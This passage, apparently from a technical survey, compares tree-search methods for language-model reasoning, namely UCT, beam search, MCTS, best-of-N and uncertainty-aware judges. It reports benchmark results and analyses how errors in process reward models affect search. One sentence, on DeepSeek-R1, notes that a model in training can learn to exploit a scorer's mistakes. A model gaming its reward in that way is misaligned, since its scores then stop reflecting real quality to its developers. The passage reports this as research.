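| 4 | 36% | 59% | 61% |
| 8 | 59% | 83% | 71% |
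| 16 | 83% | 97% | 86% |
| 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 97% |

How accurate a judge must be to be useful depends on the number of completions. With one completion, any judge better than a coin toss is worth using. But with 32, simple sampling almost always finds the answer, so a correct choice by the judge gains very little and a wrong one loses the answer.

By the same calculation, a less accurate judge should suffice on harder problems. If the better step succeeds only 2% of the time, the accuracy needed with 32 completions drops to 58%. But Yu and colleagues found larger losses on harder problems, which suggests that the judges' accuracy fell faster than the required accuracy did. A real beam search also chooses at every step, so its errors accumulate.

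An upper-confidence search divides its visits between the two steps instead of committing to one. If the judge's average scores for the steps differ by 0.10 and C = 1, then 32 visits split into about 19 and 13, as in the earlier example of a biased judge. If every visit completes a solution, the search succeeds 98.6% of the time when the judge favours the right step and 94.5% when it favours the wrong one. The judge then needs to be right about 66% of the time to break even, instead of 97%. But the search also gains less from a good judge. Even a perfect judge adds only 1.4 points to the 97.2% success rate of sampling both steps equally.

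### When the search can go back

UCB can return to a branch that scored poorly if the budget allows enough visits, whereas beam search never revisits a branch it has dropped. Suppose only one of eight first steps can lead to the answer, and the judge scores it 0.4 and the other seven 0.8. A beam search that keeps four steps drops the good one immediately. UCB with C = 1 tries every step once and, ignoring noise, tries the good one again on visit 16.

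If each visit completes a solution, that return to the branch may be enough. If each visit only adds and scores one more step, an eight-step solution needs at least eight visits to the branch, each extending the same path. The eighth would come after about 180 visits in total, which is more than a typical budget in mathematics allows. With C = 0.1, even the second would come only after about nine million visits in total, so in practice the search would discard the branch as completely as beam search does.

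*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that backtracking can help. Their system, WLTS (Width-Limited Tree Search), chooses nodes by an upper-confidence score but limits how many it keeps at each depth, which pushes the search towards complete solutions. Qwen3-14B served as both generator and judge. In 19 of the 111 solved cases from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the search first reached a wrong final answer and found the right one only after returning to an earlier point. Nearly all the solved cases involved some backtracking, but that is weaker evidence because this kind of search routinely jumps between branches.

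A search can also backtrack too often. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an MCTS run on a mathematics problem that repeatedly abandoned promising steps, including some with an estimated value of 1.0, and repeated work. The paper gives the exploration bonus as the suspected cause but didn't test other settings, because a single tree could use 20 million tokens and cost about $100.

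### Tree search and best-of-N under the same judge

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested several methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The methods shared the same generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the same judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose miscalibration Park and colleagues had measured.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated, millions |
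|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Beam search, 4 kept | 71.8% | 202 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search on stored scores | 46.0% | 652 |

MCTS used eleven times as many tokens as best-of-N without a significant difference in accuracy. Its lower average is due to one set of multiple-choice science questions, on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-N scored 74.0%. On the other 22 sets, MCTS averaged 73.0% and best-of-N 72.6%. MCTS solved three more of the 30 problems than best-of-N in each of the two AIME sets, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

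The PRM was more reliable later in a solution. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This correlation was generally higher on problems like those in the PRM's training data. Cinquin and colleagues' version of MCTS completes a solution from each new node and uses only the finished solution's score, which they think explains why it ranked best among the tree searches. Best-first search, which always extends the unfinished solution with the highest stored score, produced a final answer in only 53% of cases.

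Xu and colleagues compared MCTS with best-of-N on other models. A trained PRM judged Llama-3.1-8B's work, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B judged their own, reasoning at length before each verdict. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested a PUCT search with Llama2-7B on GSM8K and on Game24, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. They had fine-tuned the generator on each task and trained the value model on that generator's solutions. In the table, a ratio of 1 means MCTS and best-of-N generated the same number of tokens.

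| Test | Tokens, MCTS relative to best-of-N | Accuracy, MCTS minus best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Cinquin and colleagues, 23 sets | 10.9 | −1.5 points |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | +1.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 2.8 | +4.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | +2.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, closer budgets | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Ugadiarov and colleagues, GSM8K, small budget | 0.1 to 0.6 | +2.6 |
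| Ugadiarov and colleagues, GSM8K, large budget | 4.6 to 5.1 | +0.2 |
| Ugadiarov and colleagues, Game24, small budget | 0.1 to 0.8 | +20.3 |
| Ugadiarov and colleagues, Game24, large budget | 1.6 to 2.4 | +28.8 |

With Qwen3-14B, MCTS was 2.4 points ahead of simple sampling when it used three times the tokens, and slightly behind when the budgets were closer. Beam search did better than both, with 41.3% accuracy on about 21,000 tokens per problem, while MCTS used 115,000 tokens to reach 41.2%.

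The small-budget results of Ugadiarov and colleagues are the strongest evidence here for tree search, which was more accurate with fewer tokens. However, their value model had the advantage of being trained on the same task and generator. Part of the gap may also come from better information about finished solutions, because their search can use a rule or a trained model to reward these, while best-of-N relied on the value model alone. On Game24, for example, a rule can check whether the expression equals 24.

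In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B with a PRM scored 63.0% on MATH500 with MCTS and 59.3% with beam search, but MCTS used about twice as many tokens. With the model's own confidence as the judge, the scores were 61.4% and 57.0%. A version of MCTS that allocates its budget by uncertainty also scored 61.4% with this second judge while using slightly fewer tokens than beam search, so extra tokens don't explain the advantage there.

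When Xu and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained PRM with Llama itself, MCTS fell from 56.1% to 42.1% and best-of-N from 54.3% to 40.2%. MCTS stayed about two points ahead, mainly because of one set of 40 competition problems, whereas Chen and colleagues' simulation might suggest that a weaker judge favours best-of-N. Self-evaluation helped neither method much, since a single attempt without search scored 39.6%.

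### DeepSeek-R1's abandoned tree search

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, tried tree search early on and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs their decisions from the technical report, lists the difficulty of training a detailed value model as one reason. Without a good value model to guide the search, the generator could not keep improving by learning from what the search found. The developers also dropped process reward models (PRMs), which score intermediate steps, because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and a model in training can easily learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

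This experience concerns training, where the generator changes in response to the judge's scores over many rounds. During search at inference, the generator stays fixed. The search can still favor overrated branches, but the generator isn't trained to produce more of them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) suggests that majority voting or MCTS could complement the model's long reasoning.

The report's own figures show that a judge may have little room to improve on majority voting. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% on a single attempt, and a majority vote among 64 attempts raised this to 86.7%. At least one of the 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect judge choosing among them would have solved only one more problem than the vote. A tree search could beat that judge only by solving problems that all 64 independent attempts had missed.

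### Baselines, costs and metrics

Some of the most favourable reports compare search with a single attempt. Wei and colleagues cite gains of 10–40% from MCTS on tasks with reliable checks, measured against greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer by always choosing the most probable next token. *ExACT* (2024), which applies a version of MCTS to agents that use websites, reports a relative improvement of 66% over an agent that makes one attempt. These gains may well be real, but they combine the benefit of search with the benefit of trying more often. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) instead compares MCTS with beam search and best-of-N, and describes it as more accurate than both but also more compute-intensive.

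*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) proposes a fairer test, which counts a method as worthwhile only if it is more accurate than majority voting that uses the same amount of compute. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, was less accurate than majority voting on this test for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. MCTSr and similar tree-search systems use this kind of rewriting to create their nodes, though the result doesn't cover tree search directly.

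Methods that generate the same number of tokens can still differ in total compute and running time. Xu and colleagues count only the generator's tokens. A beam search that generates 20,000 tokens in steps of 512 needs about 40 judgments, whereas ten complete answers need ten. When the judge reasons at length before each verdict, the extra judgments could use more compute than generating the solutions. Tree search also takes longer because it has to wait for earlier results, while independent samples can run in parallel. With Llama-3.1-8B and a trained PRM, best-of-N took 1.2 seconds per problem and MCTS took 15.6. This thirteenfold difference is close to what Chen and colleagues found two years earlier.

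The choice of metric explains another part of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which favours varied samples and counts a correct solution even if no one could identify it. For code with reliable tests or for formal proofs, a program can identify the correct solution, so coverage is the right measure and their results are a serious warning. Without such a check, the judge must also choose the final answer. In the tests by Cinquin and colleagues, eight samples contained a correct answer for 79.8% of problems, but best-of-N returned one for only 72.7%, barely more than the majority vote. Repeated sampling can therefore have much better coverage than a tree search but about the same accuracy.

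More search can make results worse because of how the search chooses its steps, not only because of the judge's errors. In experiments by Ugadiarov and colleagues, PUCT's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.7% at a medium budget to 53.6% at a large one. In the trees that led to wrong answers, the search had concentrated on a few steps and neglected alternatives. They then changed how the search chooses its next step. The new version uses sequential halving, which splits the budget evenly among the candidates, drops the worse half and repeats until one is left. It also adds random variation to the choice of candidates.

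With the same value model, accuracy at the large budget rose to 58.4%. In a separate test, switching from sequential halving back to PUCT lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting accuracy against budget before relying on UCT for a new task. Such a plot would have shown the decline, but finding its cause still required testing a second selection rule with the same scores.

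## Can the selection rule use the judge's own uncertainty?

UCT gives two siblings with the same number of visits the same exploration bonus, even though the judge may have learned from thousands of solutions that resemble one and none that resemble the other. RAP's bonus shrinks with every visit, even though visits don't reduce the error in a stored score. A useful allowance for that error has to differ from node to node, and several systems try to obtain one by estimating how uncertain the judge is about each node.

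### Limited training and random outcomes

A score of 0.5 can have two quite different causes. The generator may really complete the solution correctly half the time. Or the scorer may have seen so few similar steps that its training data would fit a prediction of 0.1 as well as one of 0.9. Researchers call the randomness of the outcome aleatoric uncertainty, and the uncertainty due to limited training epistemic uncertainty. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, apply the standard way of separating them to process reward models. For an outcome that is either right or wrong, it amounts to

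total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p,

where p is the success rate that one version of the scorer predicts, and both the average and the variance run over the versions that fit the training data. The average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part and the variance of p is the epistemic part.

Suppose two versions of the scorer both predict 0.5 for one node. The total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. For another node they predict 0.1 and 0.9, which gives the same total variance, but 0.16 of it is epistemic. Both nodes have an average score of 0.5, so the average can't be used to tell which one has epistemic uncertainty. Sampling completions and checking them would help with either node, but visits that only collect more judgments from the same scorer don't reduce the epistemic part.

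### Four ways to estimate what a judge doesn't know

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units on each pass. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, each pass gives a slightly different score, as though it came from a different version of the scorer, and the variance of these scores serves as the uncertainty estimate. This method needs no new training, but each extra score requires another pass.

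An ensemble is a set of scorers trained separately on the same data, and their disagreement is the estimate of uncertainty. Training several complete language models takes a lot of compute, so practical versions share most of the network. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) uses an ensemble of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to one model. Its uncertainty measure is zero when the members agree.

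Repeating the prompt works with any judge that writes its scores, but it mainly measures random noise, not persistent bias. A judge can also describe its uncertainty in words. *TreeSeeker* (2026), a system for research that requires many searches, has a text-based rule that estimates each branch's value, remaining uncertainty and risk. These estimates are also model judgments and can have persistent biases.

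A Bayesian model over text embeddings assumes that similar texts tend to have similar values. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and related texts get similar lists. The model's uncertainty is lower for a node whose embedding resembles those of nodes already observed.

Selection rules use the uncertainty estimate in different ways. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023), an early example, ranks states by value divided by uncertainty, so it favours states with confident scores. A very small uncertainty can therefore outweigh a large difference in value. For example, a state with a value of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1 gets 9, while one with a value of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.01 gets 30.

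Some uncertainty measures describe the generator rather than the judge. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* measures how much the embeddings of sibling steps differ. When the embeddings are similar, the method keeps only the highest-valued siblings and gives each of them fewer children. With Qwen3-32B and the model's own confidence as the judge, this cut MCTS's token use on MATH500 from about 134,000 to 14,000, while accuracy was 88% before and 89% after. But the measure would be low for a group of similar steps even if the judge were badly wrong about them.

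### Epistemic MCTS: passing uncertainty up the tree

The idea of carrying a value model's uncertainty through the tree is older than its use with language models. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) developed it for AlphaZero and MuZero, game-playing programs that search with learned models, in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*. They point out that such a search converges on the best choice according to the learned model, which may be very bad in reality.

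Their method estimates two numbers for each new node, its value and the variance of that value. The backup sends both up the tree. Selection then picks the child with the highest

Q + β·σ + C·√(2 ln N / n),

where σ is the estimated uncertainty of Q and β sets its weight. The usual bonus stays in place.

The variance of a single run through the tree is the sum of the variances of the rewards along the way and of the value at the end, each reduced by the discount factor. A reasoning search usually has no rewards along the way and no discount, so all the variance comes from the value at the end. A child's σ is the average of the standard deviations of the runs that have passed through it.

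If the errors in those runs were independent, averaging would reduce them. But the same model supplies all the values, so the errors may be correlated, and Oren and colleagues use an upper bound that allows for this. Suppose four runs end at nodes with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their σ is 0.15, whereas assuming independence would give 0.08. A hundred more runs to equally uncertain nodes would leave σ at 0.15, while the ordinary bonus would keep shrinking. σ falls only when the search reaches nodes with smaller standard deviations, which is appropriate if errors persist across runs.

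The formal guarantee requires a large weight β on σ. β has to be about 4.5 for a bound that holds with 95% probability, so a σ of 0.15 adds 0.67 to a score between 0 and 1. In practice, β can be tuned for each task.

Oren and colleagues tested the method on writing programs in Subleq, a language with a single instruction, where the agent gets a reward only for a program that solves the task. The harder task, copying the input to the output, has a known solution of six addresses chosen from 16, so there are on the order of 16 million possibilities. Agents that used uncertainty found a correct program after far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero. They did best when the uncertainty depended on how often the agent had seen a program's effect on an example, rather than the exact program. On Deep Sea, a grid with a single rewarding path, the full method also beat an otherwise equivalent agent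 that didn't use search to estimate uncertainty.

When these agents try something in an unfamiliar area, they receive a true reward and train on it, which reduces their uncertainty about that area. *OLIVIA* (2026), which chooses actions for language-model agents, relies on the same process. Its bonus reflects how uncertain the learner is about an action in the current context, and each observation reduces that uncertainty. *MLE-World* (2026) also gets real feedback. It predicts the results of several machine-learning programs, can add a bonus for uncertain predictions, and then runs one program. The paper calls its uncertainty measure an empirical proxy, not a formal confidence bound.

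A reasoning search with a fixed judge has no such feedback. Choosing an uncertain step adds more scores from the same judge, but the judge does not get better at scoring that kind of step during the search. Epistemic MCTS also assumes that the learned estimates are unbiased, so σ covers their scatter around the truth but not systematic error.

### An uncertainty-aware value model

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, tried to repair the flaw they had found in guided search, which falls behind repeated sampling as the number of samples grows. They gave a value model ten small output components on top of one shared language model. For a partial solution that the language model represents as a vector x, a sampled value is

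v = x·b + x·(W + W₀)·ζ,

where x·b is the ordinary value estimate and ζ is a random list of ten numbers that sets how much each component counts. W₀ contains random weights that stay fixed, and training adjusts W to cancel them. For familiar kinds of solution, W cancels W₀ almost completely, so different draws of ζ give nearly the same value. For unfamiliar ones, much of W₀ remains and the values scatter. The large model processes each partial solution only once, after which extra draws cost very little.

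The selection rule is a form of Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933. Thompson sampling draws one plausible value for each option and picks the option with the highest value, instead of adding a bonus. Yu and colleagues extend this to choose a group. Each draw of ζ scores all the candidates, and the highest-scoring one joins the group. This repeats until the group has enough different members. If the draws keep producing candidates already in the group, the rule adds one at random.

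Suppose candidate A has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and candidate B has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A rule that ranks by mean plus one standard deviation always picks B, by 0.80 to 0.75. Thompson sampling picks each candidate with the probability that it is the better one. If the values are independent and normally distributed, it picks B about 26% of the time.

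The experiments used Mistral 7B on GSM8K, with beam search and eight continuations per partial solution. The table shows the coverage each method achieved.

| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary guided search | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Uncertainty-aware search | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

At 16 solutions, uncertainty-aware search recovers nearly all the coverage that ordinary guided search had lost, but it only matches repeated sampling while generating roughly eight times as much text per solution. At eight solutions, it leads repeated sampling by 2.8 points, but 16 independent samples reach 90.8% coverage with about a quarter of the text. With one solution, it scores 7.6 points below ordinary guided search, because a random draw sometimes discards the candidate with the best estimate and there is no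 second solution to compensate.

Yu and colleagues also ranked candidates by mean plus one standard deviation, the closest equivalent to UCB. This did worse than ordinary guided search, which ignores uncertainty. Ranking by the probability of being the best candidate did better than the UCB ranking, and the group version of Thompson sampling did better still. Yu and colleagues attribute UCB's poor result to its preference for candidates with extreme uncertainty and its scoring of each one independently. Another likely reason is that beam search never backtracks. In a bandit, an optimistic choice that turns out badly still corrects the estimate, but in beam search, a poor candidate that is kept takes a place another could have had.

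Some of the benefit may come from randomness rather than the uncertainty estimates. The same researchers had earlier improved selection by drawing candidates at random, weighted towards high ordinary scores. The new comparison doesn't include that method, so it can't show how much the ten components add. More direct evidence comes from selection steps where at least one candidate could lead to a correct answer. The uncertainty-aware method reduced the number of steps that lost every such candidate by 14% where these candidates were rarest and by 6% elsewhere.

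The method depends on a reasonably good value model. Yu and colleagues report that using uncertainty helped little on the harder MATH problems, where the value model was poor, and they recommend improving that model first. They also acknowledge that a prediction with low uncertainty can still be wrong.

### Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search

Song and colleagues applied dropout to existing process reward models and first checked whether the scores varied more on unfamiliar solutions. They ran beam searches on 50 questions from MATH500, ten times for each pairing of two generators with two scorers, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. When the generator's style differed from the scorer's training data, scores varied considerably more and the searches were less accurate. In one real example, an incorrect candidate step scored higher than a correct one, but its score also varied far more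 under dropout.

This shows that dropout variance responds to a change of generator. A search needs the variance to be higher for wrongly scored nodes than for their correctly scored siblings from the same generator. The comparison between pairings doesn't test that, and it covers only four pairings. The variance also depends on the dropout rate, which worked best at about 0.10 for the Qwen scorer and 0.07 for Math-Shepherd. It therefore needs tuning and doesn't directly estimate the score's error.

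The search method, UATS (Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search), proceeds as follows at each step.

1. It scores every candidate seven times with dropout on and calculates the average and the variance.
2. It labels candidates above an uncertainty threshold as unfamiliar. The published threshold is 0.003, presumably a variance, which would mean a standard deviation of about 0.055.
3. It adds a bonus of 0.3 × √(2 ln t / K) to the average of each unfamiliar candidate, where t is the step number and K the number of passes. If the total comes within 0.04 of the best familiar candidate's average, or exceeds it, the candidate gets extra passes.
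4. It divides the new children among all the candidates according to their updated averages. A candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about 1.65 times as many children.

At step five, the bonus is about 0.20, so an unfamiliar candidate gets extra passes if its average is no more than 0.24 below that of the best familiar candidate. UATS then allocates children to candidates with high averages, without using the bonus or the variance in that calculation. It therefore uses optimism only to decide which scores to check again.

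The extra passes reduce only the error that dropout itself introduces. If a candidate step's scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, the average of seven passes has a standard error of 0.07, and 28 passes halve it. But if the scorer overrates the step under most dropout patterns, the average will stay too high even with more passes.

Even so, UATS did well in the experiments, which covered 15 pairings of generator and scorer and gave all methods the same computing budget. One scoring pass took 32 milliseconds and writing a step took 571, so seven passes took about 40% as long as writing a step. The table shows mean accuracy over all pairings and budgets of 4 to 256 candidate solutions. REBASE distributes child nodes according to single scores, and DORA also tries to spread them over different lines of reasoning. In the adaptive version of UATS, a small network trained on MATH problems adjusts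 the thresholds and budgets during the search.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| REBASE | 65.7% | 12.2% |
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| UATS, fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| UATS, adaptive | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text gives 73.7% for the adaptive version on MATH500, but its detailed results average 72.4%. With fixed settings, UATS beat DORA fairly consistently on MATH500, leading in 14 of the 15 pairings, though once by only 0.01 points.

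When Song and colleagues removed the uncertainty estimates from the version with fixed settings, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 2.1, 4.3 and 6.8 points in three pairings, with the largest drop for Llama-3.1-8B and Math-Shepherd. But the reduced version scored each candidate in a single pass instead of averaging seven, so noisier scores alone could explain the drop. A fairer control would keep the averaging and ignore the variance. Accuracy rose as the number of initial passes increased from two to about seven, which could be due to better averages or better uncertainty estimates.

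### Does the bonus reduce regret?

Song and colleagues support their approach with two mathematical propositions about a search that picks one candidate at each of T steps. One concerns a search that trusts single scores. It assumes that unfamiliar candidates turn up at a step with probability ε, that the search then chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and that each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. Expected accuracy is then at most

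starting value − T·ε·ρ·Δ.

With a starting value of 0.9, ten steps, ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.80. The loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, because the assumptions set a minimum average loss per step. These assumptions can't all hold for very long solutions, since the limit would reach zero after 90 steps.

The other proposition concerns a search that draws K versions of the scorer at step t, averages their scores, and picks the candidate with the highest

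average score + √(2 ln t / K).

If K grows at least in proportion to t, the total loss is at most of order ε·√(T ln T). This grows more slowly than T, so Song and colleagues conclude that accounting for uncertainty changes regret from linear to sublinear.

That improvement comes entirely from averaging more judgments, not from the bonus. The bonus depends only on the step number and the number of judgments, which are the same for every candidate at a step, so adding it can't change which candidate ranks first. The proof also works for a search that picks the highest average, because if every average is within U of the true value, the candidate with the highest average is at most 2U worse than the best one.

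Averaging helps here because the proposition assumes that the scores are unbiased, meaning that the average over all versions of the scorer equals the true value. This rules out the persistent error that makes unfamiliar steps dangerous. If all the versions share a bias large enough to reverse the ranking, the search makes the same wrong choice however large K is, and the loss can again grow in proportion to T.

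The number of judgments per candidate also has to keep rising, whereas UATS starts with seven passes at every step and adds more only for selected candidates. With K fixed at 7, the bound grows slightly faster than T. For ten steps and ε = 0.2, it allows a loss of about 2.5, although accuracy can't fall by more than 1. Setting K = t gives 2.8. The bound is therefore uninformative at the length of a typical solution, even if its assumptions hold, so the experiments are better evidence for UATS than the theory.

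### Choosing between a new answer and a revision

In *Wider or Deeper?*, Inoue, Misaki and colleagues (2025) present AB-MCTS (Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search), which uses Thompson sampling in a search over complete answers. Their starting point is that a language model can always write another answer to the same prompt, but UCT has no score for an answer that doesn't exist yet. Earlier systems avoid this problem by fixing the number of children per node in advance.

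At every node, AB-MCTS can move down to an existing child or use an extra option, generating a new one. For each option, a statistical model predicts a distribution of scores for the next answer the search would produce by taking it. The search draws one score from each distribution and follows the option with the highest. If that option is an existing child, the search repeats the choice there. The distributions narrow as scores accumulate.

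One version of the method, AB-MCTS-M, groups the answers descended from the same child and shares information across groups, so the scores of existing children also inform the prediction for a new one. The simpler AB-MCTS-A compares only two options at each node, writing a new answer or continuing with the existing ones.

The scores come from outside the model, for instance from running a program on test cases. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 128 model calls per problem.

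| Method | LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | CodeContest, GPT-4o | CodeContest, DeepSeek-V3 | ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 37.8 | 37.9 | 43.2 | 15.0 | 18.6 |
| Standard MCTS, five children per expansion | 36.7 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| AB-MCTS-M | 38.9 | 40.6 | 44.6 | 12.3 | 16.0 |
| AB-MCTS-A (Gaussian) | 39.1 | 40.2 | 43.4 | 13.0 | 18.3 |

AB-MCTS has a small lead on the two sets of programming problems. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, repeated sampling is ahead with both models at this budget. With DeepSeek-V3 and up to 512 calls, AB-MCTS eventually overtakes repeated sampling. AB-MCTS differs from standard MCTS in both its selection rule and its freedom to add children, so comparing the two doesn't show what Thompson sampling contributes by itself.

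AB-MCTS models uncertainty about the next answer's score, which depends mostly on what the generator writes. It has no separate term for errors in the scoring. If a judge consistently overrated one group of answers, each new score would narrow the estimate for that group around a value that is too high. Inoue and colleagues state that their approach assumes a reliable evaluator.

### A bonus based on text embeddings

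Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, mainly propose a training method, but they also describe a tree search called SearchLLM. It selects nodes by

r + λ·σₜ,

where r is a reward model's score, λ is the weight of the bonus and σₜ comes from a Bayesian linear model over embeddings. For a node with embedding φ,

σₜ² = φ·A⁻¹·φᵀ + σ², with A = ΦᵀΦ/σ² + αI,

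where Φ contains the embeddings of all the nodes expanded so far, σ² is the assumed noise in the rewards, α controls the uncertainty before the search has seen anything and I is the identity matrix.

If embeddings have length 1, α = 1 and σ² = 0.1, every node starts with a σₜ of 1.05. After the search expands one node, σₜ drops to 0.44 for another node with the same embedding but stays at 1.05 for one with an orthogonal embedding. Expanding a step therefore also lowers the bonus for similar steps. UCT would give the substitution opening a fresh bonus each time the model reworded it, whereas this formula would give a reworded version a smaller bonus as long as its embedding was close to that of the version already expanded.

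The formula uses only embeddings, not scores. Two nodes in equally explored regions get the same bonus, whether the reward model is accurate about both or badly wrong about one. In ordinary Bayesian regression, σₜ shrinks because the model has observed rewards near that point, but in SearchLLM it shrinks because the search has expanded similar nodes, without observing any true reward. The bonus is a better visit count that measures how much of the space the search has covered. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses a similar formula explicitly for that purpose, repeatedly picking the answer least like those already chosen.

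SearchLLM beat a majority vote among ten answers on four of eight test sets, including AIME 2024 (23.3% against 16.7%), and did worse on the other four, including GSM8K (83.0% against 87.4%). The AIME lead is two problems. Li and colleagues judge that the search falls short of the simpler vote, and they attribute this to the difficulty of training a sufficiently accurate value model. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the reward model.

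### When all the scorers make the same mistake

Ensembles and dropout measure disagreement among scorers, so they miss errors that all the scorers share. Suppose each of ten scorers has errors with a standard deviation of 0.20. The table shows what happens as their errors become more alike.

| Correlation between the scorers' errors | Typical spread among the ten scores | Typical error of their average |
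|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

As the correlation between the scores rises, their spread falls and the error of their average rises. At a correlation of 0.9, a search that treated the ten scores as independent would estimate the standard error of their average as 0.02, when it is actually 0.19.

There are good reasons to expect high correlations. Dropout only produces variants of one network. The ten components in the value model of Yu and colleagues share a language model, and if that model represents a correct step and a flawed one with the same vector x, all ten must score the two steps identically. Separately trained scorers usually learn from the same labels. If the labels record how often a strong generator finished each solution, every scorer will overrate steps that a weaker generator can't finish. With more training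 data, the scorers' disagreement would approach zero, but the overestimate would remain.

Forcing the members to disagree doesn't solve this. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* constrains its adapters during training to keep the uncertainty measure from collapsing, so it can still guide exploration. There, a program checks every solution, so wrong beliefs are eventually tested against true rewards. In a search that relies only on a judge, forced disagreement would add uncertainty without showing which scores are wrong.

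A selection rule based on scorer disagreement can do worse than one based on visit counts when the scorers agree on a wrong value. Suppose the better of two branches has a true value of 0.80 but scores near 0.50, while the other correctly scores 0.70. If the scores for each branch have a standard deviation of 0.20, Thompson sampling with independent normal draws picks the better branch 24% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.03, it picks that branch about once in 800,000 draws. UCB with a bonus of √(ln N / n) doesn't use the scorers' agreement and would give the better branch about 10 of the first 32 visits. Epistemic MCTS has the same protection because it keeps the visit bonus and adds its uncertainty term to it.

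## Should a search be optimistic about scores it cannot check?

UCB treats uncertainty as a reason to try a branch. This makes sense with slot machines, where overestimating a machine is safer than underestimating it. A player who overestimates a machine will play it, and its real payouts will bring the estimate down. But if the player avoids a machine after underestimating it, no new payouts arrive and the mistake can last forever.

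In a search guided by a judge, trying an overrated step may not correct its score. The visit may return a stored score, another score from the same judge, or the judge's score for a continuation that contains the same error. The step then keeps its high score, and an optimistic search visits it more. A visit exposes the mistake only if it adds information the judge didn't have before, such as a finished solution that a program can test or a later line that makes the flaw obvious.

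### The same uncertainty can point either way

Song and colleagues report a beam search on a MATH problem in which Qwen2.5-7B wrote two competing steps and Math-Shepherd scored the incorrect one higher. The step with a calculation error scored 0.85, with a variance under dropout of 0.032 (a standard deviation of about 0.18). The correct step scored 0.76, with a variance of 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 0.03).

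| Rule | Wrong step | Correct step | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score plus one standard deviation | 1.03 | 0.79 | wrong |
| Score alone | 0.85 | 0.76 | wrong |
| Score minus one standard deviation | 0.67 | 0.73 | correct |

The optimistic total for the wrong step is above 1, higher than any true value can be. Subtracting more than 0.61 standard deviations is enough to pick the correct step. Thompson sampling with independent normal draws would pick the wrong step about 69% of the time.

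UATS, the method of Song and colleagues, would give the wrong step extra scoring passes. If the step's average score stayed at 0.85, it would then receive about 1.6 times as many children as the correct step.

In the opposite case, a correct step in unusual wording gets a low score with high variance. Suppose such a step scores 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and a familiar but useless sibling scores 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Adding one standard deviation ranks the correct step first, at 0.78 against 0.73, while subtracting one ranks it second, at 0.42 against 0.67. The variance indicates how far off a score may be, but not whether it is too high or too low.

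Worst-case theory doesn't show whether a search should be optimistic about scores it cannot check. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) studies how to choose among options using a fixed set of data, with no further trials. Rules that rank options by their average plus or minus a margin can be optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. With a suitable margin, all three kinds come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case regret.

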